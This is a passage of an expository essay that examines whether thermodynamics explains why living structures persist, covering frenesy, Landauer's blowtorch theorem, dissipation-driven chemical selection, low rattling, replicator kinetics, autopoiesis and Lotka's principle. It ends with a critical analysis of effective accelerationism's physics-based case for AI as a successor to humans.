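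In the January 2026 version of his lecture notes, Maes criticises what he calls a "folk" idea, that driven systems organise themselves to relax towards equilibrium, perhaps as fast as possible. He regards dissipation as only one aspect of their behaviour. By August he was proposing that frenesy selects among the structures that a drive makes possible. He compares this with a flute, in which the breath supplies the energy but the shape of the pipe determines the note.

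The proposal is less informative than it sounds. Frenesy includes every part of a path's probability that does not change sign when the path is reversed, so it must contain whatever entropy production leaves out. Predicting which structure will form still requires the actual rates. Maes acknowledges that nobody yet has a practical way to assign an activity to a large collection of interacting particles, the case that matters most for the origin of life.

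Frenesy also sometimes depends on dissipation. The January notes show that for particles that diffuse continuously, the entropy production and the distribution of positions together determine the average frenesy. For particles that jump between separate states, as in the two-channel example, this holds only close to equilibrium.

### Conditions along the route

In 1975 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that entropy and its rate of change are not enough to characterise a steady state. Comparing two states also requires looking at the conditions along the whole route between them, including places where the system spends almost no time. The result is now known as the blowtorch theorem.

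A particle in a thick liquid can rest in either of two equally deep wells, separated by a barrier 10 k_BT high. At a uniform temperature, it spends equal time in each. Suppose a blowtorch doubles the temperature along part of the left-hand slope, covering half the barrier's height. This reduces the heated half's contribution to the exponent in the escape rate from 5 to 2.5, so the effective barrier is 7.5 from the left and 10 from the right. The particle then spends about 12 times as long in the right-hand well. Neither well has changed, so comparing the wells alone could not have predicted this.

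Maes gives a version without a blowtorch, in which a particle moves around a ring of cells and one of the links between cells is slow. Suppose there are ten cells and a push strong enough that the particle moves only forwards, at a rate of 10 jumps a second through nine of the links and 1 jump a second through the slow one. It spends one second in the cell before the slow link and a tenth of a second in each of the others, so it is in that cell 53% of the time. Without the push, it would spend 10% of its time in each cell, however slow the link.

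The theorem bears on life. Landauer quoted the physicist Charles Bennett as saying that we cannot find out whether life is a planet's preferred state, or only a long-lasting one, just by comparing the living planet with a lifeless one, because we also have to consider the transitions between them. Showing that a living planet dissipates more than a dead one would therefore not answer Bennett's question.

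Where a system dissipates energy can matter more than how much it dissipates. A tippe top is a round spinning top that turns over and ends up on its stem. Friction with the table makes it flip. Air drag also dissipates energy, but it does not flip the top. Maes sees this as an example of the same selectivity, though he grants that ordinary mechanics already explains the top completely.

### When more dissipation makes a living system work worse

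If organisms lasted because they dissipate, we might expect their machinery to work better the more it dissipated. Baiesi and Maes tested this on three models of processes inside cells.

Their first model was of the motor protein kinesin, with rates fitted to experiments and a load about 80% of what would stall the motor. They raised the concentration of ATP from 1 to 10 millimolar, which they treat as the normal range in cells. Dissipation rose throughout, but efficiency, the share of the chemical power that went into pulling the load, peaked at about 3.5 millimolar and then fell. However, a cell might sometimes do better with a fast motor that wastes fuel.

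The second case is stronger evidence because Baiesi and Maes changed only a kinetic quantity. They simulated a chemical oscillator as a model of a cell's daily clock and varied one activity parameter, which sped up or slowed down a reaction and its reverse equally. Raising the parameter from 0.6 to 1.2 steadily lowered dissipation. The clock kept time best at about 0.84. At 0.68 it dissipated more, but its periods were less regular.

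The remaining model describes sensory adaptation, in which a cell's response to a steady stimulus returns to its usual level. Baiesi and Maes varied the noise in the feedback that restores this level and found that the error was smallest at an intermediate rate of dissipation. An earlier study of the same kind of model had reported a general relation between dissipation, speed and accuracy. According to commentary on that study, faster or more accurate adaptation always uses more energy per unit of time. Baiesi and Maes's simulation contradicts this general claim, though a trade-off could still hold when everything except the energy supply stays fixed.

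Baiesi and Maes add two examples from other work. In models of DNA copying with error correction, a higher concentration of building blocks can increase both the entropy production and the share of mistakes. In a model of another motor protein, myosin V, changing how often the motor makes certain transitions, both forward and backward, can reverse the direction it walks.

These cases refute the idea that more dissipation is always better, but that idea is fairly easy to refute because, as Baiesi and Maes point out, one can always make a cell work worse by adding a wasteful process. All three of their models need some dissipation to work at all. England claimed only that a drive can favour states with a history of dissipation, which does not imply that those states will work better if they dissipate more. The cases are stronger evidence against the popular version of his idea, which treats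 the rate of energy use as a measure of how advanced or durable something is.

### Molecules in a temperature gradient

A result from chemistry seems at first to support a dissipation principle. *Dissipation-driven selection in non-equilibrium chemical networks* (Busiello, Liang and De Los Rios, 2019) models molecules that drift between a hot box and a cold one. Each molecule can be in a high-energy state, A, or in one of two low-energy states, B and C, which have equal energies. The barrier between A and C is lower than the one between A and B, so molecules switch between A and C faster.

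B and C are equally common when the boxes have the same temperature, but C becomes more common when the temperatures differ. The hot box lifts molecules into state A, and some of them drift to the cold box, where they drop to B or C and release heat. Most take the faster route and land in C. In a simple chain of reactions, the most populated states are at the end of the fastest-dissipating paths. Busiello and colleagues attribute this to a thermodynamic need to carry heat from hot to cold.

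The effect of a single fork is modest. When molecules move between the boxes very quickly, C outnumbers B by a factor of

1 + tanh(ΔE δ) tanh(Δε δ)

ΔE is the energy of A above B and C, Δε is the difference between the two barriers, and δ is half the difference between 1/k_BT in the cold box and 1/k_BT in the hot one. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1. Suppose the boxes are at 300 and 350 kelvin, and ΔE and Δε are both 10 k_BT at the colder temperature. C is then about 1.4 times as common as B, and no choice of values can raise this factor above 2. The factors multiply when forks follow one another, so ten such forks, all biased in the same direction, would make the last state about 24 times as common as the first.

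A larger temperature difference does not always strengthen the selection. When Busiello and colleagues replaced the two boxes with a continuous gradient, C's advantage grew with the temperature difference up to a peak, then shrank towards zero. Once most of the space is very hot, molecules cross both barriers easily, so the difference between the barriers hardly matters.

The result supports the kinetic view at least as well as it supports a dissipation principle. B and C have the same energy, so a molecule that goes up in the hot box and down in the cold one produces the same entropy whichever state it passes through, and the paths differ only in speed. Busiello and colleagues say that the barriers break the symmetry between B and C, and that the fastest-dissipating states become hard to identify once several paths connect the same pair of states.

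Liang, Busiello and De Los Rios (2021), in *Dissipation-driven selection under finite diffusion*, then gave B a lower energy than C, while keeping the faster reaction for C. The winner now depended on how quickly molecules moved between the boxes:

- With very slow movement, the molecules in each box settle into equilibrium before they leave, so B leads because of its lower energy.
- At intermediate speeds, molecules that reach the cold box in state A have time to drop into C but not into B, and C leads.
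- With very fast movement, each molecule changes boxes many times before it reacts. It experiences a blend of the hot and cold rates, and B leads again.

With the barriers that Liang and colleagues chose, C leads over a roughly 22,000-fold range of speeds at which molecules move between hot and cold. In these models, molecules move equally readily in both directions, so the movement itself produces no entropy. Changing its speed alters how much heat the reactions carry, but the speed is a kinetic quantity, and changing it alone changes the winner twice. Fast dissipation along the path to C is therefore not enough to put C in the lead.

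### Low rattling

England has since worked on a principle that looks at how a driven system moves rather than how much work it has absorbed. He is one of the nine authors of *Low rattling*, which Chvykov, Berrueta and colleagues published in *Science* in 2021. Rattling measures how strongly and in how many different ways a system jiggles when it is in a given arrangement. To calculate it, one records many short bursts of motion from that arrangement and works out how widely the velocities spread. Rattling, R, is half the logarithm of the determinant of their covariance matrix, a number that grows with the overall spread. The predicted chance of finding the system in the arrangement is

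P ∝ e^(−γR)

where γ is a constant that has to be fitted to the data. Sand on a vibrating plate behaves in a similar way. It collects along the lines where the plate hardly moves, because the vibration throws it out of everywhere else.

Chvykov and colleagues tested the rule on a small group of robots inside a ring. Each robot has two flapping arms and cannot travel by itself, but the robots push one another around when their arms collide. When the arms repeated a fixed pattern, the group moved chaotically until it fell into one of a few orderly cycles, where it tended to stay. These cycles had low rattling, and the group generally spent less time in arrangements with more rattling, roughly as the formula predicts. The order weakened when the arms moved more randomly.

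The two-channel example shows why such a rule can work. For a system that jumps between states, the closest counterpart of rattling is the rate at which it leaves each state. The molecule leaves state 1 at a rate of 74.0 per second and state 2 at 8.74 per second. The ratio of these rates, about 8.5, exactly equals the ratio of the time it spends in state 2 to the time it spends in state 1. When there are only two states, the exit rates are enough to determine the share of time the system spends in each.

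With more states, how often the system enters each state also matters. In the ring of ten cells without a push, suppose the particle crosses each ordinary link 5 times a second in either direction and the slow link 0.5 times. It leaves the two cells beside the slow link at a rate of 5.5 times a second and the others at 10. The particle still spends equal time in all ten cells, because the slow link also lets it in less often. A rule based on leaving rates alone would wrongly give each of those two cells 1.8 times as much time as each of the others. Jacob Calvert and Dana Randall found in *A local–global principle for nonequilibrium steady states* (2024) that the rule's accuracy depends on how much the leaving rates vary compared with the other influences on occupation, and on how closely the rates and those influences are correlated.

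The low-rattling rule largely replaces dissipation with a kinetic quantity. The spread of velocities is the same whether time runs forwards or backwards, so rattling belongs with frenesy rather than with entropy production. An arrangement can have low rattling because it absorbs little energy, or because it absorbs a lot and turns it into smooth, regular motion. The rule therefore gives no general reason to expect energy use to rise. The drive is still essential because it produces the rattling, and the same arrangement may rattle strongly under one drive and weakly under another.

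This also better explains the simulation by Kachman, Owen and England, in which energy use rose with catch bonds and fell with ordinary ones. In both cases the particles ended up in networks they were slow to leave.

### What England's formula leaves to the rates

England's formula includes kinetics in its return factor, which compares the chances of returning to the start from each outcome. Baiesi and Maes's expression for the rates shows when that factor equals 1. Suppose a system can reach either of two outcomes with the same energy in one step, releasing 10 k_BT on the way to j and 5 k_BT on the way to k. The work factor then favours j 148 to 1.

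If the two channels are equally active, however, j is only 12 times as likely as k. The step that releases more heat is harder to reverse, so the return factor cancels half the exponent in the work factor. The full factor of 148 applies only if the two return rates are equal, which requires the channel to j to be 12 times as active as the channel to k. England's assumption that outcomes have similar return probabilities is therefore a substantial claim about kinetics. A drive can make it true, as in the three-site model by Perunov and colleagues, but the formula does not guarantee it.

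Over long times the return factor matters less, but the rates still matter. After enough circuits of the two-channel loop, the molecule is equally likely to return to its starting state from state 1 or from state 2, so the return factor is 1. The work factor then accounts for the whole 8.5-fold preference for state 2 (with heat in place of work, since the energies are equal). Yet the paths that end in state 2 release about 2 k_BT less heat on average than those that end in state 1, because a molecule found in state 2 has usually been waiting there for a while and releasing no heat. The factor of 8.5 comes from the exponential average, which gives most weight to rare paths that run against the drive. Swapping the speeds of the channels turns it into a preference for state 1, so the formula can't predict which state is preferred unless those speeds are known.

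## The case that copying, selection and self-repair explain persistence

Living things partly set the rates that determine which states last. A cell makes enzymes that speed up some of its reactions, and it repairs its membrane and copies itself. Some chemists and biologists therefore hold that thermodynamics permits life, but living things persist because of what they do with the energy they take in.

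### Two meanings of adaptation

In the Chemistry World article on Horowitz and England's simulated chemistry, the science writer Philip Ball distinguishes two meanings of "adaptation". It can mean an immediate physical response to changing conditions, as when a chemical equilibrium shifts after a disturbance, or the gradual fit that natural selection produces among things that copy themselves. Sweating involves both, since evaporation cools the skin by ordinary physics and people have sweat glands because of natural selection.

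Ball compares the simulation with the evolution of giraffes. Only tall animals can reach the highest leaves, so a population may grow taller over generations as its taller members leave more offspring. Some of the simulated mixtures also came to use a hard-to-reach energy source, but they did so without any copying.

The results may look alike, but they differ once conditions change. If the drive stops, the mixture relaxes to equilibrium and loses its match to the surroundings. But a giraffe that eats from the ground in a zoo still has long-necked calves, because inheritance lets a lineage keep and build on an improvement after the conditions that favoured it have gone.

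### How a population outlasts its members

The chemist Addy Pross uses the term "dynamic kinetic stability" for the way a replicating population outlasts its members. Pross and Pascal (2013), in *The origin of life*, give the example of cyanobacteria, photosynthetic bacteria that have kept a recognisable form for billions of years. According to *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems*, this stability depends on the balance between how fast replicators form and how fast they are lost, regardless of their free energy.

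Suppose two replicators have plenty of food. Replicator A copies itself at a rate of 1.0 an hour, decays at 0.5 an hour and releases 100 k_BT of heat per copy. Replicator B copies at 0.8, decays at 0.2 and releases only 20 k_BT per copy. While the food lasts, the number of each grows as

N(t) = N(0) e^((b − d)t)

where b is the copying rate and d is the decay rate. The net growth rate is 0.5 an hour for A and 0.6 for B. From equal numbers, B leads by e^(0.1 × 24), or about 11 to 1, after 24 hours, even though A copies faster and releases five times as much heat per copy.

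Heat doesn't enter this calculation, so swapping the two heat figures would leave B's lead at 11 to 1, provided that both exceed the minimum England derived for replicators. At first B's population releases less heat than A's, but it grows faster, and after about 18 hours its copying releases more in total. B won by decaying slowly, but anyone who measured only the total heat at the end of the day might conclude that selection had favoured dissipation.

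Scarcity can change which replicator wins. If copying slows in proportion to the food available, a population stops growing when food falls to a fraction d/b of its abundant level. This fraction is 50% for A and 25% for B, so B can keep food too scarce for A to survive. A third replicator that copied at 2.0 an hour and decayed at 1.2 would outgrow both while food was abundant, but it would stop growing at 60% and so lose to either of them once food ran short. Dynamic kinetic stability therefore depends on the surroundings as well as on the replicator. Pross and Pascal accept that researchers can quantify it only for related replicators that compete for the same resources.

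Pross and Pascal propose that persistent replicating systems tend to evolve towards greater dynamic kinetic stability, and they treat Darwinian fitness as a special case. The proposal is nearly true by definition, and they call the general law behind it "almost axiomatic". It becomes informative when someone measures copying and decay rates without first looking at which replicator won.

Experiments with RNA, a relative of DNA that can both carry information and speed up reactions, lend the idea some support. Pross and Pascal cite Tracey Lincoln and Gerald Joyce's finding that two RNAs that helped make each other replicated quickly and could continue indefinitely, while the best single RNA replicated slowly and could not keep going. Nilesh Vaidya and colleagues later showed that a cooperative cycle of three RNAs could outcompete the same RNAs acting individually. Added complexity can therefore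 help replicators persist. However, *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* notes that very few laboratory systems combine copying with continuing destruction, as the theory requires.

The term has also spread beyond replicators. *How Was Nature Able to Discover Its Own Laws—Twice?* applies it to fountains and waterfalls, which last as long as water and energy keep arriving. These don't copy themselves, so this use leaves out the competition between variants that gave the original idea its explanatory power.

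### What thermodynamics still has to provide

This kind of copying needs a supply of free energy. If copies turned back into their ingredients as easily as they formed, the mixture would approach equilibrium, where free energy determines how much of each chemical is present. *Towards an evolutionary theory of the origin of life* (Pascal, Pross and Sutherland, 2013) therefore treats conditions far from equilibrium as necessary for dynamic kinetic stability.

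Pross and Pascal (2017), in *How and why kinetics, thermodynamics, and chemistry induce the logic of biological evolution*, argue that a system can stay far from equilibrium only if it also has barriers that stop its chemicals from reacting immediately. A catalyst can then exploit energy-rich molecules that react slowly on their own. This helps explain why life's first catalysts might have increased dissipation without any law that favours it, since each would have let energy dissipate through reactions that rarely happened before.

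They also simulated a case in which persistence and dissipation seem to move in opposite directions. A chemical resource enters at 0.01 moles per litre a minute and slowly breaks down by itself. A replicator that feeds on the resource settles at a concentration of 0.2 moles per litre and consumes 0.008 moles per litre of the resource a minute. Adding a predator that feeds on the replicator cuts the replicator's concentration to 0.033 and halves its consumption to 0.004. The predator persists, so the system has become more complex while the replicator consumes less of the resource.

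The simulation is weaker evidence against maximum entropy production than Pross and Pascal suggest, because they count only the resource that the replicator consumes. In a steady state, everything that enters must leave, so the amount of resource that breaks down by itself rises from 0.002 to 0.006 a minute. If both routes end in the same waste, total dissipation hardly changes. The system still becomes more complex without dissipating more, though its dissipation may not fall.

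Their other counterexample is the high yield with which cells turn nutrients such as glucose into cell components. The process produces only slightly more entropy than the second law requires, and Pross and Pascal infer that cells have evolved to minimise entropy production. The high yield is good evidence that cells don't burn fuel as fast as they can, but it doesn't show that they minimise total entropy production, because an efficient population can still produce more entropy by growing larger, as B's did.

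### Systems that make their own parts

Copying cannot explain how a mule, which is almost always sterile, stays alive for 30 years. In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed that living things persist by continually producing themselves, which they called autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self-making". A cell's reactions make the components that carry out those reactions, including the membrane that holds them together.

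But other things also seem to keep themselves going in a loop. The heat of a candle flame melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it. *A Tale of Two Principles* reports the criticism that Varela's account does not clearly distinguish life from a candle flame or the water cycle.

Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, try to solve this by separating processes from constraints. A process transforms or uses up matter, as when a cell breaks down sugar. A constraint affects how a process runs but remains unchanged over the time the process takes. Blood vessels, for example, channel oxygen to the body's cells and keep their shape as it passes. An enzyme binds to a molecule, speeds up a reaction that might otherwise take centuries, and then returns to its original form. In Baiesi and Maes's terms, the enzyme raises the activity parameter without changing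 the entropy of the step.

Over longer times, constraints wear out. Ribosomes, which build a cell's proteins, replace worn-out enzymes using instructions in messenger RNA, and the process leaves both the ribosomes and the RNA intact. The enzymes therefore depend on the ribosomes. Constraints form a closed set when each one depends directly on another member and also helps to produce or maintain another. Montévil and Mossio add that the set must not divide into two separate closed sets. Only the constraints are closed, so the system still needs food and gives off waste and heat.

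An engine's cylinder makes expanding gas do work, but the engine does not build its own cylinder. A cell uses some of the work it does to rebuild the structures that made the work possible, an idea that Montévil and Mossio take from the biologist Stuart Kauffman. They do not count the water cycle as self-maintaining in this sense, because clouds, rain and rivers turn into one another without constraining one another, while the ground and the sun shape the cycle from outside. The distinction is less clear than this suggests, since a river cuts the channel that then guides it. But the channel does little to keep the rain falling, so the cycle does not fully maintain itself.

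Closure explains how self-repair is possible, but not how long it will succeed. An old animal's organs depend on one another in the same way as a young one's, yet damage accumulates faster than its body can repair it. The theory therefore needs rates as much as the theory of replicators does. Montévil and Mossio also admit that we usually don't have a complete list of the constraints in an organism.

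Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, think closure is highly unlikely outside biology. Montévil and Mossio observe that a computer's components do not disintegrate when someone takes it apart. This is one reason to doubt that present AI systems maintain themselves in this sense.

### What a system needs to know

Many organisms maintain themselves by responding to information about their surroundings. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, propose a way to measure how much this information matters. Their method scrambles the correlations between a system and its environment, lets both run as before, and compares the system's condition at a chosen later time with what it would have been without the scrambling.

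They measure that condition, which they call viability, by how narrowly the system's probable states are concentrated. A living bacterium occupies a tiny fraction of the arrangements its atoms could take, whereas its decayed remains could be in vastly more. Viability is the negative of the entropy S of this spread, so the value of the information is

ΔV = S(scrambled) − S(actual)

Swapping rocks between fields barely affects how many crumble within a year. Moving hurricanes to other stretches of warm sea under cool air has little effect on how they fare over the next hour. But a bird that remembers where it hid food is more likely to die within the year if someone moves it to a random forest. The hurricane and the bird both dissipate energy to persist, but they can be told apart by how much such a move affects their persistence.

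Kolchinsky and Wolpert also analyzed a small model. An agent starts in the middle of five places in a row and knows which one holds food. It can eat if it is within one place of the food, and it dies if it goes too long without eating. Knowing which of the five equally likely places holds the food amounts to 2.32 bits of information, but only 1.37 bits affect survival, because the agent can eat at once if the food is in any of the three central places. Scrambling all the information lowers viability by 22.1 bits after five steps, about 9.5 times the number of bits scrambled.

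At room temperature, acquiring one bit of useful information can take as little as about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of work. If that bit identifies which of two places holds a hamburger containing a million joules, and there is time to visit only one, having it increases the energy obtained by half a million joules on average. The benefit depends on what the information is about, which can hardly be inferred from the heat released in acquiring it.

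The answer depends on the investigator's choices, such as the timescale. Losing its memory might hardly harm the bird over an hour, even if it would over a year. The test also measures lost viability at one fixed time, so it would have to be repeated at several times to show how much sooner a scrambled system fails. Low entropy does not guarantee that a system has kept its identity. Kolchinsky and Wolpert point out that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy. They considered measuring a system's existence by its distance from equilibrium, including its entropy production, but found no necessary link between the size of such flows and the capacity for self-maintenance.

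### Lotka's principle of maximum energy flux

Selection might still push life towards greater energy use. In *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution* (1922), the American biophysicist Alfred Lotka argued that organisms compete for available energy, so the advantage goes to those best at capturing it and using it to preserve their species. If some energy is going unused, organisms that can tap it will multiply without taking energy from others, and the total flow through living things will rise. He concluded that natural selection tends to make this flow as large as the constraints on the system allow.

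He gave American farming as an example. The country's annual food crop contained about 1.37 × 10¹⁴ kilocalories, enough for some 105 million people. If crops grew twice as fast and farmers harvested them twice a year, the same land could feed twice as many people with no more plants standing in the fields on average. Energy flow would double because matter would circulate faster.

The argument requires unused energy and, where growth takes more material, unused matter. When the energy supply is limited, Lotka expected the most economical organism to win. Van Valen's *Evolution as a zero sum game for energy* later developed the theory for that case, in which one organism's gain is another's loss. Lotka also warned that selection can act only on the variants that arise. He thought suitable ones would probably appear sooner or later, but he did not say what "compatible with the constraints"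 meant. This is a serious gap, because almost any flow of energy is the maximum under some set of constraints.

The laws of physics imply that organisms need free energy, but not that those which gather more will leave more descendants. An animal may use all the energy from its extra food in searching for that food. Bettencourt therefore overstates the case in *Maximum Power as a Physical Principle of Evolution* by saying that Lotka's idea must be true because it follows from the laws of physics. In a companion paper, *Natural Selection as a Physical Principle*, Lotka himself wrote that the laws of thermodynamics rule out certain events without determining which of the others happen, and that natural selection supplies information they cannot.

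### Power and dissipation

The ecologist Howard Odum extended the idea to non-living systems and wanted to make it a fourth law of thermodynamics. In 1955 he and Richard Pinkerton applied a result from electrical circuits that shows why maximum power differs from maximum dissipation. A 10-volt battery with an internal resistance of 1 ohm delivers the most power, 25 watts, to a device whose resistance is also 1 ohm, and loses another 25 watts as heat. Short-circuiting the battery would dissipate 100 watts but deliver no power to the device.

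*Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) connects Lotka's principle to entropy production on the ground that a system generally produces more entropy when more available energy flows through it. This is reasonable when a system grows without changing its design, but a system can also gain useful power by wasting less of the energy it already takes in.

*Thermodynamics of metabolic energy conversion under muscle load* (2017) attributes the maximum power principle to a misreading of Lotka, who was concerned with capturing free energy. It treats maximum power as one possible way for a driven system to operate. The charge is only partly fair, since *Maximum power in evolution, ecology and economics* quotes Lotka's definition of energy flux as the available energy "absorbed by and dissipated within the system" per unit of time. Lotka did connect selection with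 dissipation, but only through the energy that organisms capture.

### The evidence for and against Lotka

Some experimental evidence favours Lotka. *Evolution Under Competition Increases Population Production* reports that three single-celled species, including the alga *Tisochrysis*, all evolved under competition to sustain a greater total volume of cells without lowering their maximum growth rates. The study attributes the gain to net energy intake and growth that fell less steeply as the cells became crowded. However, net energy intake can be higher because cells capture more energy or because they use less, and only the first would fit Lotka's idea.

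*An Evolution Based on Various Energy Strategies* (Gusev and Martyushev, 2021) simulates competition, inheritance and variation among agents that use energy in different ways. Under strong competition, the strategy with the greatest total dissipation succeeded, but other strategies could succeed under other conditions. Total dissipation also rises when a population grows for some other reason, as replicator B's did, so the result does not establish that dissipation caused the success.

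The long-term rise in life's energy use has another possible explanation. *Natural reward as the fundamental macroevolutionary force* (2019) suggests that as larger and more complex organisms evolved, those higher in the food chain drew on energy already stored in the organisms below them. Energy use would then have risen as a by-product, without high-energy species directly outcompeting low-energy ones. This would weaken the evidence for Lotka's mechanism, though organisms that exploit a new energy source also fit his argument about unused supplies.

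The year Lotka wrote, he came across a book by James Johnstone that claimed almost the opposite, that living processes slow the increase of entropy. Johnstone was thinking mainly of plants, but he expected selection to remove wasteful activity in animals too. Lotka replied that the arrival of animals in a world of plants must at first have sped up dissipation, and that Johnstone needed to consider plants and animals together. Both could be right at different stages, if energy use rises when a new source becomes available and avoiding waste matters more once competitors have claimed it.

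Lotka thought his principle applied to people as well. He wrote that humans had enlarged the wheel of life and made it "spin faster", and that in doing so they had probably been unconsciously fulfilling a law of nature.

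## The case that thermodynamics makes AI the successor

A century after Lotka, the founders of effective accelerationism urged people to deliberately follow a law of energy. They expected intelligence to spread further in machines than it could in human bodies.

A Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos announced the e/acc movement in May 2022, as The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* recounts. On July 10, he and a co-founder known only as bayeslord posted the argument behind it in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), which offered what they called a physics-first view of the movement. Jezos is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google and then founded Extropic, which designs computers based on thermodynamics. Forbes revealed his identity in December 2023, and he explained his reasoning at length that month in an interview published as Lex Fridman Podcast's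 *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*.

Verdon has kept defending acceleration. He debated Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, in a debate that the investment firm a16z reposted in April 2026 as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* Buterin wants to accelerate more carefully so that people do not lose control of AI or let a few hold all the power. According to its chapter list, the a16z crypto show's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* starts with thermodynamics and turns later to whether to slow AI down. England does not appear to have replied publicly to e/acc.

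### The argument in seven steps

Jezos and bayeslord wrote the *Notes* quickly, as a list of loosely connected points. Put in order, their argument runs as follows, with the kind of claim in brackets:

1. Matter under a drive rearranges itself to capture more free energy and turn it into more entropy. (Physics, resting on England's conjecture.)
2. Life arose in this way, and evolution is a special case of the same process, because more replicators use up free energy faster. (Physics applied to biology.)
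3. Intelligence does the same work on a shorter timescale, by recognising patterns that help an organism find resources. (Biology.)
4. States and companies are "meta-organisms" that do it on a larger scale, and capitalism is a form of intelligence that directs resources to whichever of them are most useful to civilisation. (Social theory.)
5. Intelligence that does not depend on biology can go further and reach the free energy beyond the solar system, where most of it lies. (A forecast, except for the point about where the energy is.)
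6. The universe therefore favours futures with larger and smarter civilisations that capture more free energy. (A forecast.)
7. We should help these futures arrive sooner. (A value.)

The physics in this argument comes from Jeremy England's work. The essay *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* points out that the *Notes* cite the paper by Perunov, Marsland and England. But the argument's first step goes beyond that paper, because England's hypothesis concerns a history of dissipation and does not guarantee anything about the future.

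The quantity being produced also changes during the argument. In the first step, matter turns free energy into entropy. By the end of the *Notes*, the aim is to turn free energy into "utility", a word that Jezos and bayeslord do not define. A forest fire produces a lot of entropy but little that is useful. Even if physics did favour rapid dissipation, we would still need a reason to think it favoured useful dissipation over fires.

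Verdon openly states the value judgement in the last step. He told Fridman that thermodynamic adaptation had brought us this far, and gave e/acc's core thesis as "that process is good and we should keep it going". He also said that according to the laws of physics the future will be "better and grander statistically". "Grander" might describe a civilisation that uses more energy, but whether such a civilisation is better is an ethical question that no law of physics answers.

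### Where the word "exponentially" comes from

The argument gets its force from the claim that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy. "Exponentially" refers to the exponential in England's formula, where extra work absorbed on the way to an outcome can multiply its probability.

The formula gives enormous numbers for anything larger than a molecule. One joule, about the energy needed to lift an apple one metre, is 2.4 × 10²⁰ k_BT at room temperature. Suppose two outcomes had the same energy and were equally easy to return from, but every path to the first absorbed one joule more. The formula would make the first more likely by a factor of e^(2.4 × 10²⁰), a number with about 10²⁰ digits. In the strongest version of the case for e/acc, such a factor would apply to the choice between a growing civilisation and a stagnant one, so human preferences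 and government policies could hardly matter.

However, the return factor in the same formula can be just as large and act in the opposite direction. Nobody knows how likely a civilisation is to return, molecule by molecule, to an earlier state, so nobody can use the formula to calculate the odds of its possible futures.

Verdon has a second, similar-sounding argument. He told Fridman that subsystems optimised for growth and replication are more likely in the future. This follows from compound growth. If two economies start at the same size and one grows by 10% a year while the other grows by 3%, the first will be about 27 times as large after 50 years. The calculation is the same whether the economies waste energy or save it, just as replicator B could outgrow replicator A while releasing less heat per copy. Much of the plausibility of e/acc's forecast comes from this kind of growth, which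 involves no claim about dissipation.

Verdon thinks growth still needs a movement to support it, even though physics strongly favours it, because the bias is statistical and beliefs can affect the result. He calls pessimism "hyperstitious", meaning that believing in a bad future makes it more likely, and he wanted e/acc to spread optimism that would work the same way. This is consistent, because a tendency can be real without guaranteeing the outcome, but it makes the size of the tendency important. A bias that pessimistic posts on social media could overcome would be far weaker than the formula seems to suggest, and Verdon does not estimate its strength.

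### Why the Notes oppose slowing down

Jezos and bayeslord base part of their opposition to regulation on a theorem by the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher. In the theorem's simplest form, the average fitness of a population rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness among its members.

Suppose half of an economy consists of firms that aren't growing and the other half of firms growing by 4% a year. The average growth rate, weighted by size, starts at 2%. It rises by about 0.04 percentage points a year at first, because the growing firms make up a larger share of the total each year. If every firm grew at 2%, the average would never change. Jezos and bayeslord conclude that a society adapts faster when it lets people try many different things, and that regulation that makes everyone behave alike slows adaptation.

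The theorem supports a narrower conclusion, because it applies only to differences in fitness that persist or pass to offspring, and fitness in this example means only growth. A factory that dumps its waste in a river may grow faster than one that pays to treat it. A ban on dumping would reduce the variance in their growth, but most people would still want the ban.

In the *Notes*, Jezos and bayeslord also object to central control on practical grounds. They argue that societies are too chaotic for anyone to predict in detail, that information degrades as it moves up a hierarchy, and that corruption at the top can damage the whole system. They think control would fail even under total surveillance. These are reasonable arguments for markets, but they don't depend on thermodynamics, and economists made similar ones long before e/acc existed.

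Verdon expects markets to provide caution as well as speed. When Fridman asked about a middle ground between stopping AI and racing ahead, he replied that companies and consumers would not put money into things that harmed them. Fridman objected that markets often lack good information and that some participants manipulate them. Verdon answered that this is why people need free speech and free access to information. His answer doesn't cover harm to third parties, because a company can profit from a dangerous system even when everyone involved knows the risks, if other people bear most of them.

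His greatest fear about AI is that a few companies and a government will control it. He declined to estimate the probability that AI will kill most people, saying the world is too chaotic for anyone to calculate it. The same difficulty applies to his own forecast of growth. He exempts it because he thinks it comes from the laws of physics, so the forecast is only as reliable as the first step of the argument.

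### What e/acc says about people

In the *Notes*, Jezos and bayeslord say that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning they don't mind whether minds run on living cells or on something else. They contrast this with transhumanism, which seeks to enhance human beings. The *Notes* do not express a wish for human extinction or say that AI should replace humanity. Jezos counts himself among the movement's "post-humanists", who think consciousness will have to move into non-biological forms to reach the stars.

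They defend this indifference by comparing attachment to the human form with the old belief that the Earth is at the centre of the universe. They also argue that humans would never have evolved if each of our ancestral species had feared the species that branched off from it. This second argument is less reassuring than they intend, since every earlier human species has either died out or turned into a later one.

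The *Notes* also claim that advanced AI would be conscious. They say that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain scale, and that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would lose out in competition, but offer no evidence for either claim. These claims matter because a civilisation of unconscious machines might capture a vast amount of energy with no one there to benefit. A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* reports that Verdon himself thinks a world with less consciousness would have less value, and therefore doubts that AI will kill everyone. This report is second-hand, but it fits the importance that the *Notes* give to consciousness.

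In 2023 Verdon forecast something milder than succession. He thought it most likely that humans would augment themselves with AI and coexist with AI that has no biological part. Fridman raised an argument by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks that natural selection favours AIs over humans. Verdon replied that people decide which AI systems to run, and that this would shape the systems much as domestication turned wolves into dogs. He was also not sure that AI alone would outcompete humans combined with AI.

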